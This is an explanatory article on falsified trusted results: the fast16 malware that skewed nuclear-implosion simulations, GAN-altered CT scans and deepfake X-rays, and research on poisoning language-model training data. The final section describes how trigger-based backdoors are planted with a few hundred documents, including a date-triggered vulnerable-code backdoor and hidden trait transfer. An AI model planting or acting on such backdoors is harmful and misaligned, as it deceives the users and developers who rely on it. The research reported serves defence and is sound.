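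Crews who doubt their GPS position can compare it with radar, depth soundings and landmarks. The British government wants international approval for ships' navigation systems to use eLoran alongside GPS, according to RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026). RNTF is a foundation that campaigns for alternatives to GPS, so it has an interest in the proposal, but the technical case is sound. eLoran uses powerful radio transmitters on land, so faking GPS alone would produce two positions that disagree. The crew would still have to work out which was false, and governments would have to build and maintain the transmitters.

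## fast16 and wrong results from engineering software

Engineers who simulate a car crash or an explosion often have no real-world measurements to check the results against, because they run the simulation to avoid a dangerous or expensive experiment. They enter the shape of an object, its materials and the forces on it, and the program calculates what happens in tiny time steps. If someone tampers with the calculation, the results come out wrong even though every input is correct.

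SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026), published in April by the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, described malware from 2005 that tampers with calculations in engineering software. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) identified the calculations as simulations of explosives compressing a nuclear weapon's uranium core.

### From a leaked list to a sample

The name fast16 became public in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the National Security Agency. One file listed drivers (programs that run deep inside the operating system) that NSA operators might find on a computer they had broken into, with notes on which ones were friendly and when to pull back. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on".

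The leak did not include the software itself. In Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, Kim Zetter reports that someone uploaded a sample that October to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files with many antivirus programs. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne came across it in 2019. He and an independent researcher, Vitaly Kamluk, tried for years to work out what it did before succeeding with the help of AI.

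According to SentinelLABS, the researchers were looking for early Windows malware that used the scripting language Lua, not for sabotage. The developers had left a file path in the sample that contained the name fast16, which led the researchers to the driver and back to the leaked list.

### How it spreads and finds its targets

One part of fast16 spreads across a network, and the driver does the tampering. The spreading part runs as a background service in Windows, looks for other computers, copies itself to them through shared folders and runs there. SentinelLABS thinks it relied on weak or default administrator passwords, while Symantec describes it using the identity of the logged-in user. It normally does not install itself if it finds any of 18 security products. It also spreads only to addresses on the local network, so it was much less likely than Stuxnet to turn up on computers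 around the world.

The driver loads when the computer starts and intercepts program files as Windows reads them from the disk. It ignores all except those built with Intel's compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. It uses 101 rules to find particular sequences of instructions in these programs, and alters the matching code in memory. The file on the disk doesn't change, so if an engineer had moved the disk to a clean computer and calculated the program's hash there, it should have matched the manufacturer's.

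Most of the rules redirect the program or record where it stores certain data. One rule inserts a block of arithmetic that scales the numbers in three lists. SentinelLABS could not tell what the lists contained. They probably contain the stresses in the simulated material along the three spatial directions, since Symantec found that fast16 alters these stresses.

### When the tampering starts

Symantec describes three tampering mechanisms. The one written for LS-DYNA, a simulation program, first checks that the engineer has chosen one of three mathematical models used for high explosives. It then acts only once a certain quantity in the simulation has risen to five times its initial value and the density of the simulated material has reached 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and Symantec's analysts say it reaches 30 only under the shock of an implosion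 device.

Above that density, the code reduces the stresses linearly, from 100 per cent of their true value at 30 grams to 1 per cent at 60. At 31.5 grams the program would give about 95 per cent of the correct value, and at 33 grams about 90 per cent. A graph of the results would change slope at 30 grams, without a sudden jump.

Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis written before Symantec's, describes the shape of this curve based on the code. Low values pass through unchanged, values in a middle range shrink along a line, and high values are replaced with a constant. Its author found the numbers 60, 48 and 19 in the code but could not say what they measured, and guessed that the sabotage would make a material look stronger than it was. If these numbers are densities, 60 and 48 match end points that Symantec gives, and 19 is the density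 of uncompressed uranium. Symantec's report does not mention the 19, so it adds support for the uranium interpretation.

An infected computer would have correctly simulated a car crash or an ordinary explosion, because neither compresses anything to such a density. It would probably also have solved standard test problems with known answers correctly.

### Which programs it was written for

To find the targets, SentinelLABS turned the driver's rules into search patterns and ran them over a large collection of software from the period. Very few files matched, and the best matches came from three engineering programs, which SentinelLABS calls candidates. Symantec confirmed one of the three and added another.

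| Program | Used for | SentinelLABS, April 2026 | Symantec, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LS-DYNA | Crashes, explosions, metal forming | Candidate | Confirmed |
| AUTODYN | Explosions, impacts, behaviour of materials | Not named | Confirmed |
| PKPM | Structural design of buildings, mostly in China | Candidate | Not named |
| MOHID | Coastal and marine water, oil spills | Candidate | Not named |

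The evidence that fast16 targeted PKPM is weak. Every matching PKPM file with a known build date is newer than the driver, most by several years, so the attackers cannot have written their rules from those files. An earlier version may have contained the same code, but short sequences of instructions can also recur in unrelated programs built with the same compiler. The evidence for LS-DYNA is stronger, because the matching copy dates from 2003 and the inserted code checks for settings that LS-DYNA uses.

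MOHID is harder to rule out by date because the matching file is from 2002, but nobody has explained why the attackers would want to falsify a model of coastal water. Symantec's analysts accept that some of the patterns could belong to other simulation programs. They told Zero Day there may be one more target, which they could not identify.

### Errors that repeat

A calculated pressure that is 5 per cent too low looks like any other result, whereas a user notices a crash at once and often gets an error message that helps to find the cause.

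Engineers who suspect a computing fault usually run the calculation again. This exposes random faults, such as those from a failing memory chip, because the results will differ. Averaging the results also reduces the error. If each of ten runs had an independent random error of about 5 per cent, their average would typically be off by only 1.6 per cent. But fast16 makes the same reduction every time, so ten runs would agree and their average would be as wrong as any single run. Engineers generally take such agreement as a sign that the computer is working, and would then look for the fault in their design.

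Checking the results on a second computer on the same network would not have helped. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that someone has tampered with the first machine. If the second is certainly clean, matching results almost rule out tampering. But if the malware always infects both machines or neither, the results match either way, and the chance is still 1 in 100. The engineer will probably feel reassured anyway. SentinelLABS thinks the attackers made fast16 spread by itself so that a whole facility would get the same wrong answers.

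Some of the errors were large, however. One mechanism Symantec found cuts values to a tenth of their original size as soon as its condition is met. SentinelLABS had described "small but systematic errors" before anyone had identified the simulations. David Albright, the physicist whose institute estimated the centrifuge losses at Natanz, told Zero Day that engineers would probably not find a reduction of 1 to 5 per cent unusual. In LS-DYNA, the reduction stays within that range only up to a density of about 31.5 grams per cubic centimetre. Symantec's analysts think an expert might have noticed something, because the code changes single values without changing others that should change with them.

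### What an independent check would need

According to SentinelLABS, checking the results on a separate system would have exposed the sabotage. That system would need to have never been on the facility's network, and to have Windows and the simulation program installed from the original discs. Copying the program from a colleague's shared folder would mean connecting to the network on which fast16 spreads. Because the malware avoids certain security products, a computer running one of them might have served as a clean machine by accident.

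Checking a result with different software helps only if the attackers have not targeted that software too. An engineer who compared LS-DYNA with AUTODYN on an infected network would have been comparing two results falsified to different degrees. On Symantec's figures, at a density of 33 grams LS-DYNA would give about 90 per cent of the true value, and AUTODYN between 73 and 94 per cent, depending on the version. The engineer would have seen that something was wrong but not known which result to trust, and might have attributed the difference to the programs' different methods.

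An easier check is to take the density and energy that the program gives for one moment, calculate the pressure on paper or on a clean computer from the equation that describes the material, and compare it with the program's figure. An error of 10 per cent should show up. Attackers could defeat this check by changing all the related values together, as they could with the consistency check in a power grid's control centre.

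A physical test, such as loading a beam until it breaks, does not depend on the simulation program, although somebody still has to trust the instruments. The engineers fast16 targeted probably could not run such tests. Albright believes that Iran's nuclear weapons research continued after 2003 on a much smaller scale, with computer simulations but no physical tests. If so, the simulations were especially important to the programme, which made them more worthwhile to falsify.

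### Makers, target and effect

The code shows which programs fast16 alters and under what conditions, and its timestamps date its components to the summer of 2005, but it does not show who wrote it. The case for attributing fast16 to the United States or an ally rests mainly on the leaked list, because the NSA evidently knew of the driver and told its own people not to worry about it. SentinelLABS also found revision marks in a style typical of Unix programmers of the 1970s and 1980s, and takes them as a sign of long-serving engineers from a government or military environment, though many countries have such engineers.

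SecurityWeek reported that attackers used fast16 in 2005, but a timestamp only shows when a program was built, and Zero Day says the date of fast16's first use is unknown. The listing does suggest that someone used it, since operators only need guidance on software they might come across. The title of SentinelLABS's report, which places fast16 five years before Stuxnet, is also misleading because it counts from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. Stuxnet's makers were registering internet domains for it by November 2005, so the two were in development at about the same time.

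Iran is the most likely target. Albright points to the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium, and says academic publications show that both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN were used in Iran during those years. Zero Day writes that experts are certain, but Albright does not rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. Albright's Institute for Science and International Security (2024) has found many Iranian modelling studies that it thinks likely breached a ban on simulating nuclear explosive devices, but those studies are recent and provide little evidence about 2005.

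The effect of fast16 is unknown. In Zero Day's account, engineers would have seen too little pressure in the core and concluded that it had not become supercritical, the state in which a nuclear chain reaction grows. They would then have wasted months trying to fix a sound design. Albright strongly doubts that the false results ever led to a faulty device.

Symantec's own test complicates this account. With the tampering active, the simulated material was compressed more than it should have been. That would be expected if the simulation understated the pressure, because pressure inside a material resists compression. An engineer watching the density instead of the pressure might have thought the design worked better than it did. Symantec's analysts leave open which way the engineers were misled, and expect that fast16 would have delayed the weapon in either case.

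The order of the driver's rules gives the only hint of how the engineers reacted. The rules fall into nine or ten groups, each written for a different build of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN, and a group for an older version comes after one for a newer version. If the attackers added groups as they needed them, the engineers may have distrusted their results and gone back to the older version, and the attackers may then have added rules for it. That would mean the attackers kept receiving intelligence about which version was in use. But the rules would be in the same order if the attackers had later targeted a second team of engineers that had never upgraded.

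### Two decades without a public analysis

The fast16 sample was available to anyone who could search VirusTotal's collection for nearly nine years before its first public analysis, which came roughly twenty years after the malware was created. When SentinelLABS published its report, only one antivirus engine on VirusTotal flagged the file as malicious, and with low confidence. A clean scan is therefore poor evidence that a program is harmless, at least when its makers wrote it for a handful of targets.

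Guerrero-Saade had the file for years before understanding it. To recognise the sabotage, a researcher had to connect a few altered instructions with a particular engineering program and then with the physics it was calculating. SentinelLABS suspects that other important samples remain unrecognised in collections because nobody has made that connection. This is plausible, but nobody can tell from a single case how many there are. Symantec's analysts say they do not know whether a modern version of fast16 exists.

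The victims may have found the malware despite the lack of a public analysis, since a secret weapons programme would have good reason to keep quiet. The driver does not run on Windows 7, released in 2009, or any later version, so the lack of an analysis does not mean that the sabotage went on for twenty years.

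## Altered CT scans read by doctors and software

A CT scanner takes X-ray measurements from many angles, and a computer turns them into a stack of cross-sectional images of the body. Radiologists, the doctors who diagnose from images, often see only this stack and never meet the patient, so anyone who alters the images before a radiologist opens them can change the diagnosis.

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, showed that a generative model can automatically add signs of lung cancer to CT scans or remove them. With a hospital's permission, they intercepted scans on its internal network. In a separate experiment, they asked radiologists and a screening program to read scans the model had altered. These scans came from a public research collection, so no patient's treatment depended on the readings.

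### Access to the scans

One night, the researchers waited for the cleaning staff to open the doors of the radiology department, then placed a small computer between the CT scanner's workstation and the network leading to the hospital's image archive. This took 30 seconds, and afterwards they could control the device from the waiting room. When they scanned a medical dummy as a test, the device could read the images because the hospital's network did not effectively encrypt them. The archive software's supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice".

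Some attackers could plant false scans over the internet, without entering the building. For *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026), Yaben, Elzer and colleagues searched the internet in January 2026 for services that use DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical images. They found 3,979 that accepted connections from strangers, and none used encryption. If such a service does not check what a visitor is allowed to do, an attacker can store falsified images on it. The researchers did not try this for ethical reasons, so it is not known how many would have accepted a false scan.

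### How the model changed a scan

CT-GAN uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One makes fake images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones, so the first learns to make better fakes. Lung nodules are rounded lumps of tissue, and large ones may be cancer. Mirsky and colleagues trained one pair of networks on nodules at least 10 millimetres across and a second pair on harmless nodules under 3 millimetres. The second pair learned to replace a large nodule with something that looks healthy.

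The program cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks its centre and has the network fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. It then adds noise like that in the rest of the scan and pastes the cube back, leaving everything outside the cube unchanged.

When the researchers pasted real tumours from other patients into ten scans without this fitting, one radiologist recognised all ten as fakes. The pasted tumours cut across airways and had the wrong noise pattern.

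### Readings before the warning

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 complete lung scans without knowing that anyone had tampered with them. A screening program that won a million-dollar competition for diagnosing lung cancer in 2017 analyzed the same scans.

| Scans | Diagnosis counted | Radiologists | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 with cancer added | Cancer | 89 of 90 readings | 30 of 30 |
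| 30 with cancer removed | No cancer | 81 of 90 readings | 26 of 30 |
| 10 genuine, with cancer | Cancer | 29 of 30 readings | 10 of 10 |
| 10 genuine, without cancer | No cancer | 30 of 30 readings | 10 of 10 |

These counts show slightly fewer errors than the paper's summary, which puts the radiologists' error rate on removals at 94 per cent and reports that the software misdiagnosed every patient whose scan was altered. The readers were almost perfect on genuine scans and almost always wrong on altered ones, so their errors came from the tampering rather than a lack of skill. The radiologists agreed that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Only one of them noticed anything odd, which was some noise where the program had removed a nodule.

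### Why the software was not a second opinion

A hospital may use screening software as a second reader to catch cancers the doctor misses. If each missed one cancer in ten, for unrelated reasons, both would miss the same cancer only one time in a hundred. But if an attacker has removed the cancer from the scan, both readers are given the same healthy-looking tissue, so their agreement is no better evidence than matching results from two computers infected with fast16.

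Mirsky and colleagues measured the agreement among their radiologists at 0.84, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and concluded that adding more would probably not change the results.

An independent check has to examine the patient in another way, such as with a biopsy or a scan at a different hospital. Repeating the scan on the same machine is not enough if the attacker's device is still in place. Mirsky and colleagues found that they could control the size of a false nodule, making it appear to grow from one scan to the next as a cancer does.

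Doctors will probably discover that a cancer added to a scan is fake when they investigate it, but by then the patient may have had a lung biopsy or surgery. Removing a real cancer from a scan is more dangerous in this respect, because a clean scan gives doctors no reason to order another test and the tumour keeps growing.

### What the warning changed

The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60 per cent of the patients with added cancer, down from 99 per cent before the warning. The warning made hardly any difference for patients with removed cancer, 87 per cent of whom were still misdiagnosed. These percentages are rough because there were only five altered scans of each kind, giving 15 readings each. But the difference makes sense, since a suspicious reader can examine a false tumour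 closely, while a removal leaves only ordinary-looking tissue somewhere in a very large scan.

The warning also made the radiologists suspect genuine tissue. Counted by location, they spotted 2 of 30 removals and wrongly suspected removals at 5 of 23 places where there had never been a cancer, so 2 of their 7 reports of an erased tumour were correct. In the test with pasted tumours, the radiologist who caught all ten fakes also called three of the ten genuine cancers fake. Acting on that judgement would have meant sending those three patients home.

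Mirsky and colleagues describe how a blackmailer could alter a few scans and demand money to reveal which ones. Renato Cuocolo raised the same possibility at a European radiology congress in 2026, according to the trade magazine MedicalExpo. The hospital would still have all its scans, but it could not safely rely on any of them until it had checked or replaced them.

### Recognising synthetic X-rays

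Most later studies test whether radiologists can recognise an X-ray that a model has generated from scratch. This is probably easier than finding a small change in a real scan, because any part of a generated image may contain clues.

RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes the study with the most readers, which the Radiological Society of North America published in March 2026. In it, 17 radiologists from six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. Before learning the purpose of the study, only 41 per cent noticed that some of the images made with ChatGPT were artificial. Once they knew, they told real from synthetic with 75 per cent accuracy on average, and individual scores ranged from 58 to 92 per cent. Years of experience made no difference. Their diagnoses were about 92 per cent accurate for both real and synthetic images, according to JUCM's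 *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, so the fakes showed diseases convincingly.

Wong, Tliba and colleagues (2026), in *GazeVaLM*, found a similar accuracy, 80 per cent, among 16 radiologists reading 60 chest X-rays. *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), an earlier paper on what appears to be the same experiment, draws a more optimistic conclusion. When the radiologists voted on each image, their accuracy rose to 96.7 per cent.

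Voting works only if each reader is right more often than wrong, and that may not hold for images from newer generators. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used more recent models from OpenAI and Google. Four radiologists caught 56 per cent of the X-rays that the models made from a written description, but only 34 per cent when the model also received a real X-ray of a healthy person to work from, which is closer to what CT-GAN does. A majority vote of three readers who make unrelated mistakes would catch 83 per cent of fakes if each reader catches 74 per cent, but only 27 per cent if each catches 34 per cent.

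The radiologists in this study also took 7.6 per cent of the real X-rays for fakes. That error rate matters more when fakes are rarer than in the study, where they made up four fifths of the images. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 X-rays and an attacker has replaced 100 of them. At the same rates, its radiologists would catch 34 fakes and wrongly suspect about 7,600 genuine images, more than 200 for each fake caught. Doctors who expect few fakes would raise fewer false alarms, but presumably catch fewer fakes too.

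### AI models as readers and as detectors

General-purpose AI models are no better at this than radiologists. The four in the RSNA study scored between 57 and 85 per cent on the ChatGPT images, and GPT-4o, which had made the images, scored highest. The six that Wong and colleagues tested scored between 50 and 72 per cent. The weakest, DeepSeek 3.2, did no better than chance but rated its confidence at 3.1 out of 4 on average. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

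In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (November 2026), Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues tested whether the answers of these models, including current ones, depend on the image at all. They erased the visible disease from 219 images, including colonoscopy pictures, chest X-rays and brain scans. Nine commercial models still reported the disease in 41 to 62 per cent of them. Some erasures may have left traces, but the rate was similar, 43 per cent, for the 20 erasures that specialists accepted as complete.

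When the models reported the erased disease, they seem to have answered partly from the question or from the surrounding anatomy. This is a fault rather than resistance to an attacker who removes tumours. The models also reported disease in 9 to 31 per cent of images that had never shown any. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model to rely on the visible evidence, and it reported the erased disease in only 10 per cent of cases. It reads images better, but an attacker who removes tumours would deceive it nine times out of ten.

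Other programs look for traces of tampering. Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *HexMIL*, note that these detectors often fail on scans altered by a generator that was not used in their training. The researchers trained their own detector on scans altered by one generator and tested it on scans altered by others, where it scored about nine points higher than rival detectors on a standard measure of accuracy. An attacker can still choose or build a new generator. The researchers also report that one earlier method detects added tumours well but has difficulty detecting removals, as the radiologists did.

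### Signing the image at the scanner

A digital signature can reveal that a scan has been altered even if the image looks real. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024), part of the imaging standard, describes a signature that the device creating an image can attach to it. Mirsky and colleagues call this the best way to detect their attack. Their device sat on the cable beyond the scanner's workstation. If the workstation had signed each scan, the signature check would have failed for any scan altered on the way to the archive or after it was stored there.

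The signature does not help if malicious software alters the scan on the workstation before signing, because the workstation will sign the false version. It also does not help if the radiologist's viewing program checks the genuine file and then displays something else. The standard has a second signature that a technician or physician uses to approve an image. According to NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026), it shows that the pixels are the ones that person saw. If an attacker altered the scan before the physician saw it, the physician will approve the false version in good faith, much as Bybit's staff signed the wrong transaction.

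*In-sensor cryptographic signature generation*, published in March 2026, proposes signing data inside the sensor that measures it, which would leave less opportunity to tamper with the data before it is signed. The idea is not specific to medicine and would be awkward to apply to CT, because a computer calculates the cross-sections from the raw measurements. A signature on those measurements would not directly cover the images a doctor reads.

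An attacker can also delete the signature. The 2020 review *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* points out that this works wherever signed and unsigned images circulate together, because an unsigned scan arouses no suspicion. Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images* relays the advice that viewing programs should warn the user when a signature is missing or invalid. In a hospital where few scanners sign their images, that warning would appear on nearly every image, and staff would soon learn to dismiss it.

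### Why hospitals rarely use signatures

The DICOM standard has offered signatures since 2001, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital archive using them by 2019. The 2020 review calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. Hospitals have little reason to ask for signatures while most of their equipment can't produce or check them, so manufacturers see little demand for adding the feature.

Managing the keys is the other main obstacle. Every scanner needs its own secret key and a certificate, a file that identifies the key's owner, and every viewing program must be set up to trust the right certificates. Certificates expire, so somebody has to renew them across machines from many manufacturers. In 2007, *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* gave the lack of a system for managing keys and certificates as a reason for slow adoption. Thirteen years later, the review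 still found no accepted standard for such a system that would suit an imaging network. Signatures usually remain trustworthy for only a few years, but hospitals may need to keep scans for much longer.

The standard has also aged. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, March 2026), which is still a draft, proposes new signature profiles, partly because most certificate issuers no longer support the old certificate format.

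Hospitals could add signatures without replacing their scanners. The 2020 review describes a proposal to put a small computer between a scanner and the archive to sign each image as it passes. Mirsky and colleagues hid their own small computer in almost the same place, so the hospital would have to protect the cable between the scanner and the signing computer.

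## Experiments with poisoned training data

Much of the text used to train language models comes from strangers' web pages, and nobody vouches for it. Researchers have poisoned their own models to find out how many such pages an attacker would have to write. They found that a few hundred are enough to teach a model a simple behaviour, and that this number hardly changes with the size of the model.

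### How a trigger becomes a backdoor

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An attacker can plant documents in which ordinary sentences break off at an odd string of characters and continue as gibberish. When the model first processes the string, it predicts a sensible continuation. The actual next token is nonsense, so the error is large, and training adjusts the weights to make nonsense slightly more likely after the string.

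A single poisoned document changes the model little. Each one surrounds the same string with different sentences and different nonsense, so over many documents the adjustments for particular words mostly cancel out, while those that connect the string with nonsense add up. Meanwhile, the clean documents keep training the model to write sensibly wherever the string is absent. After enough repetitions, the string triggers nonsense, but the model behaves normally without it. Clean documents hardly ever contain the string, so they do little to weaken the connection, which is probably why adding more of them protects the model so poorly.

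*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to a 2017 experiment with pictures of stop signs. Researchers digitally added stickers to some of the signs and changed their labels, and the trained program then misread signs with stickers. The review also defines the measures researchers use to judge a backdoor. The attack success rate is how often the trigger produces the planted behaviour. Clean performance is how well the model does without the trigger, which an attacker wants to match an untouched model's performance to avoid suspicion. Persistence is how well the backdoor survives further training and other countermeasures.

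### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of poisoned pre-training up to that time. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The amount of training text grew with the model, at about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio for making good use of computing power. The team also trained some of the smaller models on half or double that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the text and ran every combination three times.

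The poisoned models were meant to produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers had the models continue 300 test texts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. At a perplexity of 50, the next token is on average as hard to guess as one drawn from 50 equally likely candidates. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was more than 200 at the end of training for models of every size, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

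Because gibberish is a crude result, the team also tried a behaviour that requires the model to keep writing properly. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers had published its partly trained versions, and continued its training on text that included documents that switch from English to German after a trigger. They measured how often the model switched after the trigger, and how often it stayed in English without the trigger or after a similar-looking string. Poisoned documents made up between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the text, but this share made little difference to the success rates of runs trained on the same number of poisoned documents. One backdoored version of Pythia scored within a percentage point of the original on eight standard tests of language and reasoning.

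The figure of 250 depends on how the poisoned documents are spread across training batches. When the researchers fed Pythia batches containing only poisoned documents, it needed about four batches, or some 4,000 documents, to learn the switch reliably. They suspect that the model must be adjusted a certain number of times, and training adjusts it only once per batch. An attacker whose documents are scattered over the web would not normally have this problem.

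### Why the count matters more than the percentage

In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text. Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024), for example, poisoned 0.1 per cent of it. If so, large models would be fairly safe, because even a tiny share of their vast training text is more than most attackers could write and place. The table compares this assumption with what Souly and colleagues found, using the average length of their poisoned documents, 1,680 tokens.

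| | 600 million weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Poisoned documents at 0.1 per cent | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |
| Poisoned documents that were enough | 250 | 250 |
| Their share of the training text | 0.0035 per cent | 0.00016 per cent |

Getting 155,000 documents into a training set would take a large campaign, whereas one person could publish 250.

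For the developer, a constant count makes spot checks almost useless. Suppose a collection of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and somebody reads 10,000 at random. Each document has a 1 in 400,000 chance of being poisoned, so the chance of meeting at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/400,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5 per cent. If the collection doubles in size, the chance falls by half, while the attacker's work stays the same. To have an even chance of meeting one, the reader would have to get through about 277,000 documents, which is more than two years' work at a minute each.

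A program that scans all 100 million documents for gibberish would probably find these 250. But the program has to know what to look for, and an attacker who wants a subtler effect can write poisoned documents that contain no gibberish.

### Fine-tuning and larger models

The count also matters more than the share in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made hardly any difference to the attack. The researchers summarised these runs in a formula:

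success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples in it. Solving this for a success rate of 80 per cent gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit about as well, so the exact numbers should not be taken seriously. The weak effect of n is what the runs themselves show.

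They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch to German. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed an 80 per cent success rate, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, had a much stronger effect than dataset size. Cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

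Larger models may be easier to poison than smaller ones. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights. Each model trained on 5,000 examples, up to 2 per cent of them harmful. In most model families, the larger models picked up the harmful behaviour faster, though Google's Gemma-2 family probably showed the opposite trend. Every model received the same amount of data, so the result isolates the effect of size. In the pre-training runs, larger models also trained on more clean text. Souly and colleagues suggest that this offsets the larger models' tendency to learn more from each poisoned document.

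The trend is less certain for backdoors. One of Bowen and colleagues' datasets contained secure code for one year and vulnerable code for the next, to teach the models to write vulnerable code once the date changed. Larger models seemed to learn this faster, but the evidence was inconclusive. Most of the OpenAI models in the study did not learn it at all, though GPT-4o mini did to a moderate degree when 100 of the 5,000 examples were poisoned. A backdoor that depends on the date and affects only the security of code is evidently harder to plant than a switch to German, so a few dozen or a few hundred examples may not be enough for every purpose.

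Souly and colleagues also acknowledge limits to their experiment. They planted only simple behaviours, chosen mostly because they are easy to measure during training, and their largest pre-trained model was probably far smaller than today's leading ones. They did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the long further training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant. They also added the poison to their own datasets, so they did not test how hard it is to get poisoned text from the open web into a real training dataset.

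### Medical misinformation

An attacker does not need a trigger to make a model repeat a falsehood to everyone. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated such an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write fake research articles that contradicted accepted medical practice, for example by playing down the risks of an operation. They replaced part of the training text with these articles, trained models with 1.3 and 4 billion weights from scratch, and had people review hundreds of passages the models wrote.

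In the weakest attack, misinformation about vaccines replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001 per cent. The 2,000 articles needed for this cost five dollars to generate. Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, quotes the paper's figure of a 4.8 per cent increase in harmful content. The increase is presumably in percentage points, because a relative rise of a twentieth would be too small to detect in a few hundred passages. TechSpot reports that more than 7 per cent of the model's answers contained incorrect information after this attack. That is a serious fault in a medical tool, but Tangermann's article exaggerates in saying that the entire model "falls apart", since more than nine answers in ten contained no such errors.

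Ordinary testing would also miss this fault. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, including questions from medical licensing exams. An exam that covers all of medicine contains few questions about vaccines, so a model that gets them wrong loses few points. Models this small probably guess at many of the questions even without poisoning, which would hide further damage. But their size cannot be the whole explanation, because *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that GPT-4o, a much larger model, also kept its benchmark scores after fine-tuning on poisoned medical data.

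Alber and colleagues estimated that poisoning a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than 100 dollars. They scaled up the 2,000 articles in proportion to the training text. Souly and colleagues found that backdoors do not require this scaling, but misinformation may. Clean text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, but it does discuss vaccines, and a larger collection contains more correct statements about them to counteract the false ones. The two studies do not settle whether misinformation requires the scaling, though the estimated cost is so low that it makes little practical difference.

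The researchers tried three common remedies on the poisoned models. They added an instruction to follow the best medical evidence, supplied relevant abstracts from a collection of 23 million, and fine-tuned a model on about 16,000 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced the harmful answers. However, the models had not been trained, as assistants are, to follow instructions and use supplied material, so the added instruction and the abstracts might work better on a finished product.

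Checking the answers against a source that the attacker had not touched did help. GPT-4 broke each passage into simple statements linking two medical terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. A program then looked for each statement in a knowledge graph, a database of about 416,000 such links drawn from the medical literature, and treated any statement without a match as false. The check caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful passages.

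The check also raised many false alarms. About a fifth of the passages it flagged were harmless, even though harmful passages made up most of the test. The published scores imply that it flagged more than half of the harmless ones. At these rates, if a model made harmful errors in 7 out of 100 answers, the check would catch about 6 of them but also flag about 52 sound answers. It is therefore more useful for choosing which answers a doctor should review than for blocking answers automatically.

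### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

The fake articles stated their falsehoods openly, so an expert reading one could have recognised them. In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). One model, the teacher, is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers, and a fresh copy of the model, the student, trains on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often answers with a cat.

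Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with other animals. In one test, a student model based on the Chinese model Qwen mentioned wolves in 9 per cent of its answers before the training and 50 per cent after it.

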